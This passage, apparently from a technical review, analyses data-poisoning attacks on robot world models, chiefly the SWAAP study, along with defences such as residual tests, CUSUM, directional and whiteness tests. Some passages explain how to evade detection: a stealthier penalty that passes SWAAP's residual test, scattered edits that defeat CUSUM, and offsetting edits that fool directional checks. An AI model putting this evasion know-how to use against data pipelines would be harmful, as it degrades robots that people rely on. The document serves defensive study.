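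They also ran a control to test whether Stage 1 improves the attack. It keeps Stage 2 but replaces the goal model with a random one, which multiplies each number in the true next state by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The last column below shows the result of installing the Stage 1 goal model directly, which an attacker who can only poison the data could not do.

| Task | Clean | Random goal | SWAAP | Goal model installed |
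|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 ± 15 | 826 ± 26 | 775 ± 50 | 307 ± 87 |
| Dog-run | 637 ± 9 | 607 ± 22 | 478 ± 26 | 270 ± 28 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 ± 11 | 830 ± 23 | 806 ± 6 | 389 ± 39 |
| Pen-twirl-hard | 3574 ± 640 | 3024 ± 646 | 2771 ± 801 | 2743 ± 497 |
| Meta-World soccer | 1724 ± 9 | 1711 ± 26 | 1479 ± 96 | 1555 ± 102 |
| Meta-World push | 1784 ± 13 | 1476 ± 142 | 1641 ± 80 | 1464 ± 154 |
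| Stack-cube | 170 ± 16 | 137 ± 13 | 141 ± 18 | 106 ± 23 |

SWAAP lowered the average return in all twelve tasks, by 4% (cheetah-run) to 25% (dog-run). The median drop was about 11%, compared with about 5% for the random goal. The losses were mostly moderate, and at these settings the cheetah still runs and the humanoid still walks.

On Meta-World push, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a marked spot, the random control did more damage than SWAAP. It reduced the return to 1476, compared with 1641 for SWAAP. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the two poisoned models deviated from the true dynamics by about the same amount. Even installing the goal model directly reduced the return only to 1464, slightly below the random control's result. Stage 1 therefore gave no advantage over a random disturbance on this task. On stack-cube, the two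 attacks were indistinguishable.

On the other ten tasks SWAAP did more damage than the control, by a large margin on dog-run and soccer. Hu and colleagues also say that the table shows settings chosen for stealth. When they lowered the stealth weight, SWAAP's damage generally grew while the control's levelled off. This supports the view that Stage 1 finds useful directions on most tasks, though the advantage over the control is uneven at the stealthy settings.

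### Why humanoid-walk has two scores

The SWAAP study reports two attacked returns on humanoid-walk, 775 ± 50 and 521 ± 332, both with 10% of the data poisoned. The first used a stealth weight of 0.99, and the second used 0.9, which permits a stronger attack. The ±50 is the variation between ten seeds, each averaged over ten episodes, whereas the ±332 is the variation between single episodes.

A spread that wide suggests that the agent sometimes walked normally and sometimes fell early. It also makes the average much less certain. If the average comes from ten episodes, as in the planner experiments below, its standard error is about 100. The 521 is a fair indication that relaxing stealth slightly makes the attack much stronger on this task, but the random control's 826 should be compared with the 775, not the 521.

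Most of the tests that vary one setting at a time use the looser weight and the single-episode spread:

| Poisoned transitions | Fine-tuning set | Poisoned fraction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 866 ± 57 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 844 ± 94 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 5% | 739 ± 172 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 521 ± 332 |
| 1,500 | 5,000 | 30% | 242 ± 305 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 540 ± 348 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 2% | 679 ± 234 |

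At 1% the damage is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The poisoned fraction alone doesn't predict the damage, because two rows have 5% poisoned and the one with 500 altered transitions shows much more damage than the one with 250. Adding clean data seems to dilute the poison less than expected. If the victim made the same number of passes over the larger set, it also took more training steps, which could explain part of the difference. The averages are too noisy for this to be more than a hint.

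### Which parts of the attack matter?

The choice of transitions matters about as much as the choice of goal. On humanoid-walk, randomizing either one roughly halved the damage. The return was 775 when Hu and colleagues poisoned the 500 transitions that most contradicted the goal model, and 822 when they poisoned 500 random transitions. The random control, which keeps the selection rule but uses a random goal, gave a return of 826.

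Gradient matching seems to help too. Copying the goal model's predictions directly into the selected records gave a return of 727, while the full attack gave 521 at the same stealth weight of 0.9. Both are single-episode averages with wide spreads (±205 and ±332), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A simpler attack, the signed-gradient baseline, uses no goal model. It shifts every number in a recorded next state, within a fixed limit, in the direction that lowers the agent's own estimate of that state's value. On Meta-World push, its stronger setting cut the return to 1666 ± 76, close to SWAAP's 1641 ± 80. But it left the poisoned data visibly further from the clean model's predictions, so SWAAP's advantage here is stealth. Push is an awkward task for this comparison because the random control beat both attacks on it.

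The planner's settings made the largest difference. With the usual three-step plans and 512 candidate sequences, the attack lowered the humanoid's return from 855 to 594. With six-step plans the return fell from 687 to 49, and with twice as many candidates it still fell from 812 to 87. Small errors have more chance to build up over a longer plan. Hu and colleagues write that the attack is slightly less effective at longer horizons, which doesn't fit their six-step figures. Their claim does fit nine-step plans with 512 candidates, but there even the clean agent scores only 37. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, but a fall from 812 to 87 is far too large for the small sample to explain.

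### Other models, and attackers who know less

Hu and colleagues also attacked DINO-WM, a world model that plans from camera images by predicting their features. The test task, Push-T, was to push a T-shaped block into a given position. Poisoning 15% of the data lowered the success rate from 92% to 77%. Using the goal model itself lowered it to 72%, so the poisoned data reproduced most of the effect.

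In the gray-box test, the attacker had only a substitute model, trained on the soccer task. The victim was a multi-task version of TD-MPC2 with different parameters and a different encoder. Neither model could use states encoded by the other, so the attacker wrote the poison as raw observations. The victim's return fell from 1380 to 1115 on soccer and from 1290 to 1064 on push, a task the substitute was not trained on.

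Those are drops of 19% and 18%, but the spreads, which run from 382 to 692, are larger than the drops. The test also used a stealth weight of 0.1, at which CUSUM has some success against the ordinary attack on push. Hu and colleagues report no random control for this test or for DINO-WM, an important omission given the result on push. The transfer shows that an attacker may not need the victim's exact model, but it doesn't yet show that an attacker without that model can be both effective and stealthy.

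### How far the result carries

All the experiments took place in simulation, and most assume a white-box attacker. In the main experiments, the attacker edits the encoded state, a list of 512 numbers, but a robot's log is more likely to hold joint angles and camera images. To plant a given encoded state in such a log, the attacker has to find an observation that the encoder turns into it. Such an observation may not exist, or it may look odd to anyone who inspects the raw data. A pipeline that stores encoded states would be directly exposed. For other pipelines, the only evidence about their exposure comes from the gray-box test.

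Poisoned data also cannot always produce the model the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues tested this on humanoid-walk with 30% of the data poisoned and a stealth weight of 0.1, both generous to the attacker. The relative distance between the victim and the goal model shrank by about a quarter, from 0.15 to 0.11, which they call a substantial portion of the way. On pen-twirl-hard, poisoning matched the effect of installing the goal model only by producing a less accurate model. Stage 1 searches for harmful models without checking whether 500 edited transitions could produce them, and Hu and colleagues suggest optimising the two stages together. If that works, the present results understate the threat.

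Wang and colleagues read the study in much the same way in their October 2026 survey. They point out the gap between the harmful model an attacker wants and what constrained data can achieve, and they treat the raw-observation test as preliminary. In their view, SWAAP demonstrates "compromised adaptation", meaning that one round of fine-tuning on altered data degrades control, but not a cycle in which a robot with a damaged model records misleading data that damages the model further at the next update.

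An attacker using SWAAP also can't choose what the robot does wrong. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about poisoning that aims to degrade performance in general. The attack in that paper makes an agent take a chosen action when it sees a particular object, but the attacker trains and publishes the world model, and so has far more access than someone who can only corrupt a log.

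### Poison as protection

SWAAP's random control doesn't fully show whether computed perturbations do more than noise of the same size, because the control also goes through gradient matching. A November 2026 study tests this directly, on a much simpler system and for a defensive purpose.

An intruder who wants to tamper with a machine unnoticed can first eavesdrop on its signals and train a model of how it behaves. A more accurate model helps the intruder hide the tampering better. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to make that model less accurate. The defender runs a decoy system and adds small perturbations to the measurements that the intruder records.

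The attack used 30 neural networks trained on clean recordings of a simulated electric motor. For each measurement, it calculated the direction of change that would most increase each network's prediction error, then averaged these directions over the 30 networks. It did not use gradient matching. The resulting changes were applied during the two seconds after each change in the motor's speed setting, when the signals carry the most information. Thirty new networks were then trained on the perturbed recordings and compared with networks trained on recordings with random noise of equal average strength.

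Across twelve combinations of strength and sparsity, the computed perturbations typically caused a maximum error 2.1 times that from Gaussian noise and 2.4 times that from a random two-level signal. Changing only a quarter of the measurements worked nearly as well as changing all of them. The same perturbations worked against N4SID, a classical method that fits a linear model, where the maximum error was typically 9.1 times that from Gaussian noise and 8.5 times that from the two-level signal.

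Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the ratios are larger because a linear method may mistake the distortion from the perturbations for part of the motor's dynamics. The perturbations when the motor speeds up are nearly the reverse of those when it slows down, so they distort the relation between input and output the same way every time. In the earlier example, ten edits with matching signs moved the slope of the fitted line for the same reason, whereas random noise largely cancels.

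The ratios for neural networks probably need some correction. Fernandes and colleagues excluded eight models with very large errors, all from the noise conditions, which lowers the average error for noise. They excluded nothing from the N4SID comparison, where the computed perturbations did better in all twelve cases. The defender's networks also had the same architecture as the intruder's, an assumption that favours the defender and is similar to SWAAP's white-box setting. The perturbation repeats at every change of speed, so an intruder who lined up the recordings and averaged them might see it.

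## What does a residual test see, and what does it miss?

With f_ref as the reference model, a residual test flags a record in the warehouse robot's log when

‖y − f_ref(x)‖ > τ.

Here x is the recorded state and action, and y is the recorded next state. The defender sets the threshold τ from clean data, for instance at three standard deviations of the noise.

In the earlier dataset of 100 points, the true slope is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker has shifted ten targets by 1. If the defender's reference model has exactly the true slope, a clean residual exceeds 3 in absolute value 0.27% of the time, and a poisoned one about 2.3% of the time. The test is therefore about eight times as likely to flag a poisoned point as a clean one. But on average it flags only 0.23 poisoned points and 0.24 clean ones, and about 62% of the time it flags nothing. The poisoning raises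 the mean absolute residual from 0.80 to 0.83, while chance alone moves it by about 0.06 from one sample of 100 to the next.

More data doesn't help a test applied to each point separately. If 1,000 of 10,000 points were poisoned, it would flag about 23 poisoned points and 24 clean ones.

The test stops crude attacks. The three-sigma rule catches a single target shifted by 10 almost every time, but when the attacker gets the same change in slope by shifting twenty targets by 0.5 each, it flags only 0.6% of them. Attackers therefore have a reason to make many small edits, which take little extra effort if they can already write to the log.

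### De-Pois and the simpler test used on SWAAP

For their residual test, Hu and colleagues cite De-Pois, a more elaborate detector from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*. It is meant for a defender who has a small set of trusted examples but no trusted model, and it works in three steps:

1. Train a generative adversarial network (a pair of networks, one producing fake examples and the other separating them from real ones) on the trusted examples. Use it to generate enough synthetic examples to match the size of the full dataset.
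2. Train a second pair on the trusted and synthetic examples together, and keep the network that scores how closely an example resembles them. This is the "mimic model".
3. Flag any example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for the trusted and synthetic data.

If the scores are normally distributed, this cut-off flags about 2.5% of clean examples. The score depends on the input and the target together, so De-Pois is not strictly a residual test. Hu and colleagues used plain residuals, with the pretrained world model as the reference, and did not run De-Pois.

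Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy above 0.9 for De-Pois across four kinds of attack, but their regression result is weaker than it looks. On a set of house prices with one poisoned example for every five clean ones, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.838, a recall of 0.980 and an F1 score (which combines recall with precision) of 0.910. These figures are consistent only if about 84% of the test examples belonged to the class counted as positive, which at that poisoning rate has to be the clean class. The recall would then be the share of clean examples that De-Pois kept, and De-Pois would have caught only about an eighth of the poison. A filter that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy, about 0.833.

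De-Pois also depends heavily on its trusted examples. When they shrank from 5% to 0.5% of the dataset, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 70%. Poison among the trusted examples lowered accuracy by about ten points, and by much more once the poisoned share passed 20%. An attacker who knows the design can also get poison past the filter. In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) did this by building a copy of the mimic model and computing poison against the copy and the victim's model at once.

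### Length without direction

Let e be the reference model's natural error on a record, meaning the true next state minus the predicted one, and let d be the attacker's shift. The residual of the altered record is e + d, and the test measures only its length:

‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2‖e‖‖d‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two. SWAAP's penalty pulls the length of d towards the length of e. If the two are equal, the residual can still be anything from zero to twice its natural size:

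| Angle between shift and natural error | Residual, as a multiple of the natural error |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 1 |
| 180° | 0 |

A braking distance is a single number, so only the first and last rows apply. If the model predicts 38 centimetres and the robot took 40, the attacker can write 42, which doubles the residual, or 38, which removes it. An encoded state has 512 numbers, so the attacker can also choose any angle in between. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so an attacker who ignored e would raise the residual by about 41%.

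That rise is small compared with the ordinary variation between records. On humanoid-walk, Hu and colleagues report a clean residual of 0.0897 ± 0.0455, measured as a fraction of the prediction's length. If the ± is the spread between single transitions, as its size suggests, a three-sigma threshold would be about 0.23, and a typical record's residual could double and still pass.

The penalty controls the length of the shift d, not that of the residual e + d. An attacker who wanted to be certain of passing this test could instead penalise changes in ‖e + d‖. This would allow longer shifts, as long as they pointed roughly against the natural error e. A stealthier attack than SWAAP as published is therefore possible against SWAAP's own reference test.

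### Averages over a log that is 90% clean

To measure stealth, Hu and colleagues averaged the relative residual over the whole fine-tuning set, before and after poisoning:

| Task | Clean log | Poisoned log |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Meta-World push | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Humanoid-run | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Meta-World soccer | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.028 | 0.034 |

On most tasks the two averages are almost the same. But only 500 of the 5,000 transitions in each poisoned log are altered, so any change in the overall average means a change ten times as large in the average for those 500. On push, where unrounded figures are available, that average changed by about 0.006, which is negligible next to 0.080. On cheetah-run it rose by about 0.06, roughly tripling if it started near the overall average of 0.028.

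A shift no longer than the natural error can at most double a residual. Either the attack picked records that the reference model already predicted badly, or the penalty did not keep the shifts within their intended length. The estimate is rough because the poisoned average on cheetah-run varies by 0.006 between seeds, but a test of single transitions might do much better there than the averages suggest. Hu and colleagues do not report a detection rate for single transitions on any task, which leaves a gap in the evidence that SWAAP evades residual tests.

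In one side experiment, the attack wrote each altered state in both places to keep the trajectory consistent. Its average residual on humanoid-walk was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for the clean log in the main experiments, so the extra consistency seems to have made the attack somewhat easier to detect. In another side experiment, copying the goal model's predictions straight into the log gave an average residual of 0.0872, slightly below the clean log's 0.0897. A learned model's predictions lack some of the irregularity of real outcomes, so a careful defender would also look for residuals that are too small.

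Hu and colleagues also checked the poisoned states by eye. They plotted the 500 altered transitions from humanoid-walk in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The poisoned next states largely overlapped with the clean ones. They call this a qualitative check and say it doesn't prove the two are indistinguishable. The plot is weak evidence even as a qualitative check, because it drops 510 of the 512 dimensions and keeps the two in which the states already vary most. A shift of 9% of the state's length, about the size of a typical prediction error, would be hard to see in the plot whichever way it pointed.

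### Adding up the directions

In the 100-point example, the attacker's edits are invisible one at a time but all push the slope the same way. The defender can look for that by multiplying each residual r by its input x and taking the average:

T = (1/n) Σ rᵢxᵢ.

On clean data, noise makes T scatter around zero with a standard error of 1/√n. With 100 points the standard error is 0.1, and the attack also moves T by 0.1, so the defender still can't tell it from chance. With 10,000 points and the same poisoned fraction, the attack still moves T by 0.1, but the standard error falls to 0.01. The shift is now ten standard errors, even though a point-by-point test could hardly detect the attack.

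T is also the difference between the slope fitted to the new data and the reference slope, so in this example the attacker can't reduce the evidence without reducing the damage by the same amount. CUSUM also accumulates evidence, but the version run against SWAAP adds up the lengths of residuals and ignores their direction.

The directional test needs a much better reference model than the point-by-point test. If the defender estimates the reference slope from 100 clean points, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1, which new data cannot reduce, so the test cannot reliably detect an attack that shifts the slope by 0.1. To detect that shift at three standard errors with 10,000 new points, the defender needs a reference fitted to about 1,000 clean points.

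Legitimate changes in the data are harder to handle. The company fine-tunes its robot because conditions on the new floor differ from those in the pretraining data. If the floor is more slippery, braking distances will be longer than predicted, and T will move without any attacker. A directional test can show that the new data would change the model in a certain way, but someone still has to check whether that change reflects actual conditions on the floor.

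For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the average of the residual times ∇f, which is the training gradient at the reference parameters up to a factor of −2. SWAAP is designed to change this gradient. A defender could compare the gradient from a new log with gradients from clean logs of the same size, but the comparison would cover millions of directions, and clean gradients vary in all of them.

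Testing a few directions that matter is easier. If the world model's errors in braking distance have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the attacker shortens 500 of 5,000 distances by 2 centimetres each, the average falls by 0.2 centimetres, or about seven standard errors. An attacker who expected this test could bring the average back to zero by lengthening other distances on the open floor, where the change does no harm. The defender would then have to check braking near shelves separately. Hu and colleagues didn't try any directional test, so whether SWAAP would pass one is an open question.

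*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that common filters for image classifiers also assume that poison lies far from the clean data. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) notes that this assumption doesn't always hold for gradient matching. Its filter measures whether an image has moved towards another class, rather than how far it has strayed from its own. The filter passes each image through a pretrained network, records the mean and variance of the signals at many layers, and compares these with the average for each class. It removes any image that is closer to another class than to its labelled class.

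In the reported tests, the filter outperformed earlier defences, and the poisoned images it missed did not affect the model. An attacker who wants an otter classified as a Labrador has to move pictures of Labradors towards otters, and the filter looks for that shift. A numerical target, however, has no list of classes to move towards, so the defender of a world model has to guess which direction the attacker will choose.

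### When the poison shapes the reference

So far the reference model has been clean, but Koh and colleagues studied what happens when it is poisoned. Their defender tried five filters in turn, each discarding the most suspicious 5% of every class. The loss filter is close to a residual test. It fits a model to all the data, including the poison, and discards the examples that the model fits worst. The other four measure an example's distance from the centre of its class, along the line between the two class centres, from its nearest neighbours, and outside the main directions of variation in the data.

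One of their attacks starts from "decoy parameters", an early version of SWAAP's goal model. The attacker adds mislabelled test examples to the clean data and trains a classifier on the mixture. This classifier makes many mistakes but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that cancel the clean data's gradient at the decoy parameters, as in gradient canceling.

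An attacker who chooses the decoy parameters in advance can easily evade the loss filter by requiring every poisoned point to have a low loss under them. If the attack works, training on the poison brings the defender's model close to the decoy, so the poisoned points should also have a low loss when the filter scores them with that model. The method took 27 seconds to raise a spam filter's error to 17%, compared with 286 minutes for an attack that adjusted the poisoned points by following the gradient of the test loss.

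With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error on a set of film reviews from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender chose. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error rose from about 1% to 8%. It barely changed when the task was telling handwritten ones from sevens, so a filter that is nearly useless on one dataset can be adequate on another. The nearest-neighbour filter added almost no protection on any of the three datasets. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common linear classifiers, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary, and repeated points always have close neighbours.

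SWAAP's defender avoids this problem because its reference model was trained on a million clean transitions. That advantage may not last in a pipeline that fine-tunes repeatedly. If the company uses the latest fine-tuned model as the reference for the next log, any poison that got through the last round has already shifted the reference. If it keeps the original model, the reference slowly goes out of date as floors, tyres and loads change, and residuals on clean data grow. A small, regularly refreshed set of trusted recordings would help in both cases.

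### Records that depend on each other

Most of this work treats examples as independent, but each state in a robot's log leads to the next. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, considers the simplest world model that has this property:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ.

Here x is the state, u the control input and w random noise. The victim estimates the matrices A and B by least squares from one recorded trajectory, and the attacker may alter the recorded states and inputs.

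One of Russo's attacks replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. No test of the inputs alone can detect this. The estimate of B approaches zero as data accumulate, because the recorded inputs are unrelated to what the system did. The defender can detect the attack by checking whether the inputs help to predict the next state. In an example with 1,000 samples, the statistic for this check was 233 on clean data and 0.15 on poisoned data.

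Altering the states makes neighbouring residuals correlated. If the attacker changes a recorded state by Δ, the residual of the step that leads to it changes by Δ, and the residual of the step that starts from it changes by −AΔ. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, clean residuals should be "white", meaning that none helps to predict any other. Standard tests can check this one time lag at a time or over many together. Russo also tests the total variance of the residuals for both increases and decreases. Any attack computed without knowledge of the noise raises that variance on average.

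In one experiment, Russo limited the size of the attacker's changes but otherwise let the attacker make the residuals as large as possible. The variance test easily detected the attack, even when the changes were small compared with the recordings.

Russo then had the attacker maximise the error in A and B while keeping each test statistic, including the correlations at 25 lags, within a fixed percentage of its clean value. For a trajectory of 500 steps, this meant choosing 2,504 numbers. With the limit at 5%, the average error was about 2 in A and 0.15 in B (both measured by the matrix norm), and neither the tests nor a separate search for outliers detected the tampering.

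This is the clearest evidence that adding more standard tests won't necessarily stop an attacker who knows them. But the attacker had two large advantages. It could alter every record, whereas SWAAP alters a tenth, and the defender had no trusted model, so the residuals came from the model just fitted to the poisoned data. Least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, so the true model would have given a sum at least as large. Russo suggests watermarking or encrypting the data, which would make tampering detectable even if the altered values looked natural.

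Nobody has reported running a whiteness test on SWAAP. The obvious variant to test is the one that keeps trajectories consistent, since it changes both the end of one step and the start of the next. The defender couldn't use the textbook threshold, because a neural network's errors are correlated over time even on clean data. For example, a model that predicts badly on a slippery patch will do so for several steps in a row. The defender would have to compare the correlations with those in clean trajectories instead.

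### Testing the model before it drives the robot

A defender who can't find the poison in the log may still find its effect on the model. Hu and colleagues measured how far each world model's predictions were from what happened when the agent acted, again as a fraction of the length of the state:

| Task | Clean model | Model after SWAAP | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World push | 0.080 | 0.171 | 8% |
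| Lift-cube | 0.019 | 0.068 | 9% |
| Meta-World soccer | 0.033 | 0.064 | 14% |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.092 | 0.110 | 11% |
| Dog-run | 0.052 | 0.064 | 25% |

On the push task, poisoning raised the log's average residual by less than 1% but more than doubled the trained model's error. Across all twelve tasks, the median increase in error was about 76%, so Hu and colleagues don't claim that the poisoned models are indistinguishable from clean ones.

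The company could run this check before the robot goes back to work. It would hold back some trusted transitions, test the old and fine-tuned models on them, and reject the new one if its error is higher. On push, the gap is large compared with the variation between seeds (±0.002 for the clean model and ±0.011 for the poisoned one), so a few thousand trusted transitions might be enough.

This check probably works less well than the published figures suggest. Each poisoned model was scored on the states that its own planner led the agent into, and some of those may have been unfamiliar enough that a clean model would also predict them badly. Trusted transitions recorded during normal operation might not include such states. The baseline is also the model before fine-tuning, so part of the rise in error could come from fine-tuning. Prediction error is also a poor guide to harm. Dog-run lost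 a quarter of its return with one of the smaller rises in error, while lift-cube lost 9% of its return although its error more than tripled. The cartpole experiment of Lambert and colleagues showed the same mismatch.

A more direct check is to let the fine-tuned robot drive in a simulator or a closed-off part of the warehouse and compare its performance with the old version's. On dog-run, the fall in return was about six times the spread between seeds of the poisoned model, so a few test runs would probably have exposed the attack. On cheetah-run, where the return fell by only 4%, the defender would need more runs. The trial should include situations where a wrong prediction is dangerous, such as braking beside a shelf with a full load. Recordings from the trial can then serve as trusted transitions for the next update.

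## Does CUSUM catch what single-point tests miss?

A single-point residual test can miss many small edits, however long the log is. E. S. Page designed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a small but lasting fall in quality may not show in any one item. CUSUM can catch poison that a single-point test misses if the altered records come in long runs, but it does much worse when the attacker scatters them.

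### A running sum with slack

Let xₜ be the quantity the defender watches at step t, such as the size of a residual, and let m be its normal level. CUSUM keeps a running sum

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. The constant k is the slack. Subtracting it at every step stops ordinary variation from adding up to a false alarm. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet stretch doesn't build up credit that would hide a later change.

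Suppose the normal level is 0.67, the slack is 0.40 and the threshold is 2.5. Each record then adds its residual minus 1.07.

| Record | Residual | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.9 | +0.83 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 1.2 | +0.13 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 2.0 | +0.93 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 1.6 | +0.53 | 2.85 |

No residual is above 2, so a test that flags residuals above 3 would flag none of them. CUSUM raises an alarm at the eighth record because the last five residuals were all somewhat too large.

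A higher threshold h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before a real one. This trade-off favours the defender, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only linearly. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising h by 1 in this example roughly triples the time between false alarms, but delays the alarm by only two records after a change that adds 0.5 per record to the sum.

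### What the optimality theorems assume

In 1971 Gary Lorden looked for the detection rule with the shortest worst-case average delay among rules that run for at least γ steps on average before a false alarm. The worst case covers both the time of the change and the data before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of large γ, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for every γ of 1 or more, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts.

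The CUSUM in these theorems adds up log(q₁(x)/q₀(x)), where q₀ is the distribution of the data before the change and q₁ the distribution after it. If the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the mean rises from 0 to μ, this works out as μ(x − μ/2). The best slack is therefore half the shift the defender expects. For large γ, the delay is about

log γ / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q₁ is from q₀. Here D is μ²/2. For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five records to the delay. Halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long.

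The theorems assume that the defender knows both distributions, that observations are independent, and that the change persists once it starts. Tze Leung Lai relaxed the independence assumption in 1998, showing that CUSUM stays close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data when γ is large. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) gives a version for a defender who knows only a range of possible distributions, though it is generally slower than a CUSUM built on the correct distributions. The persistence assumption is harder to drop. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may not suit short-lived changes, for which a late alarm is nearly as bad as none.

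An attacker has no reason to satisfy any of these assumptions. They choose the distribution of the altered records and can leave clean records between them.

### One record in ten

In the 100-point example, the attacker shifts ten targets by one standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the defender runs CUSUM on the absolute residuals and calibrates it on clean data. Their median is 0.67, and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median, MAD for short) is 0.40. Using those as the normal level and the slack gives the sum in the table above, and the average step depends on where the poison is:

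| Data | Average step |
|---|---|
| Clean | −0.28 |
| One record in ten poisoned, evenly spread | −0.24 |
| Poisoned records in a row | +0.09 |

When poisoned records are spread evenly, CUSUM's running sum keeps returning to zero, almost as it does on clean data. When they come in a row, the sum tends to climb. Ten in a row raise it by only 0.9 on average, while chance moves it by about 2.5 over the same stretch, so CUSUM would often miss them. Longer runs are easier to detect. If 1,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, the sum would rise by about 90 if they were consecutive but stay near zero if they were spread evenly. On clean data it would almost never pass 10.

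About three quarters of the records in a stretch have to be poisoned before the CUSUM sum tends to rise. If the slack subtracted at each step offsets the attack's whole effect, more data doesn't help the defender.

A smaller slack would let CUSUM detect evenly spread poison. The poison raises the mean absolute residual from 0.80 to 0.83, and a slack of 0.14 puts the balance point between the two. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 records, the defender would detect the attack after roughly 1,200 records. But the defender would have to know the clean average to within a percent or two, and a world model's errors can easily vary by more than that from one floor to the next.

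The defender can also shorten the average delay by summing the residual times the input, as in the directional test. With a slack of 0.05 and the same rate of false alarms, the delay falls to about 600 records.

### SWAAP's CUSUM test

Hu and colleagues ran CUSUM on the length of the residual in the 512-dimensional encoded state, with the clean pretrained model as the reference. They used the median of clean residuals as the normal level and an unspecified multiple of the MAD as the slack. Each trajectory's score was the highest value its CUSUM reached, and they chose the threshold so that about 5% of clean trajectories would exceed it.

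The humanoid-walk test used 100 clean trajectories to calibrate the detector, then compared ten other clean trajectories with ten poisoned ones. The Meta-World push test used 500 for calibration and compared 50 clean trajectories with 50 poisoned ones. A higher stealth weight keeps the poison closer to the clean model's normal errors.

| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | TPR | FPR | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
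| Humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.403 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.5 | 0.530 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.382 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.99 | 0.520 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.373 |
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.381 |
| Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.347 |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.333 |

At the weight of 0.9 used in the main experiments, CUSUM flagged four of the 50 poisoned trajectories and three of the 50 clean ones on push. At the same weight on humanoid-walk, it flagged one poisoned trajectory and one clean one.

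The humanoid-walk results are weak evidence. With ten trajectories on each side, the AUC of a detector that only guesses has a standard error of about 0.13. The observed 0.520 is therefore compatible with a true AUC between about 0.26 and 0.78, and even the 0.665 at the loosest setting could be chance. The rows at 0.9 and 0.99 agree exactly, but they probably share the same trajectories, so they aren't independent evidence. With only ten clean trajectories, the FPR can only be a multiple of 0.10, so it can't equal the intended 5%.

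The push results are more informative. With 50 on each side, the standard error is about 0.06, so the 0.864 is certainly above chance, and a true AUC much above 0.62 is unlikely given the 0.509. This detector does fail on push at the stealthy setting, which is all Hu and colleagues claim.

The failure is expected from the 100-point example. SWAAP chooses which records to alter without regard to their position in the log. If the altered records are spread evenly, a 100-step push trajectory contains about ten, far below the three quarters that made the sum climb in the example. Hu and colleagues don't report how the altered records are spaced. If they cluster, for instance around the time the arm touches the object, a CUSUM restricted to those moments might do better.

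Even at a weight of 0.1, where CUSUM succeeded, accumulating residuals may not have helped much. The mean residual on push is 0.048 higher at that weight than at 0.9. If that average covers every record in the poisoned trajectories, the tenth that were altered must have residuals about 0.48 higher, which is more than the overall mean. A single-point test might have caught residuals that large, but the study has no single-point result to compare.

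### How much harm fits under the threshold?

Control engineers have studied a harder version of the problem for years. An attacker who controls a sensor in a water plant or chemical reactor may know the detector's model, slack and threshold, and can keep every reading just within bounds.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) began with ordinary attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one, they faked a high pH reading so that the acid pump kept running, and both a single-point test and CUSUM detected the attack. In another, the pump kept running after commands to switch off but sent back signals that it was off, and only CUSUM detected the attack. CUSUM also detected every random attack they tried, which is a perfect result by the usual measures.

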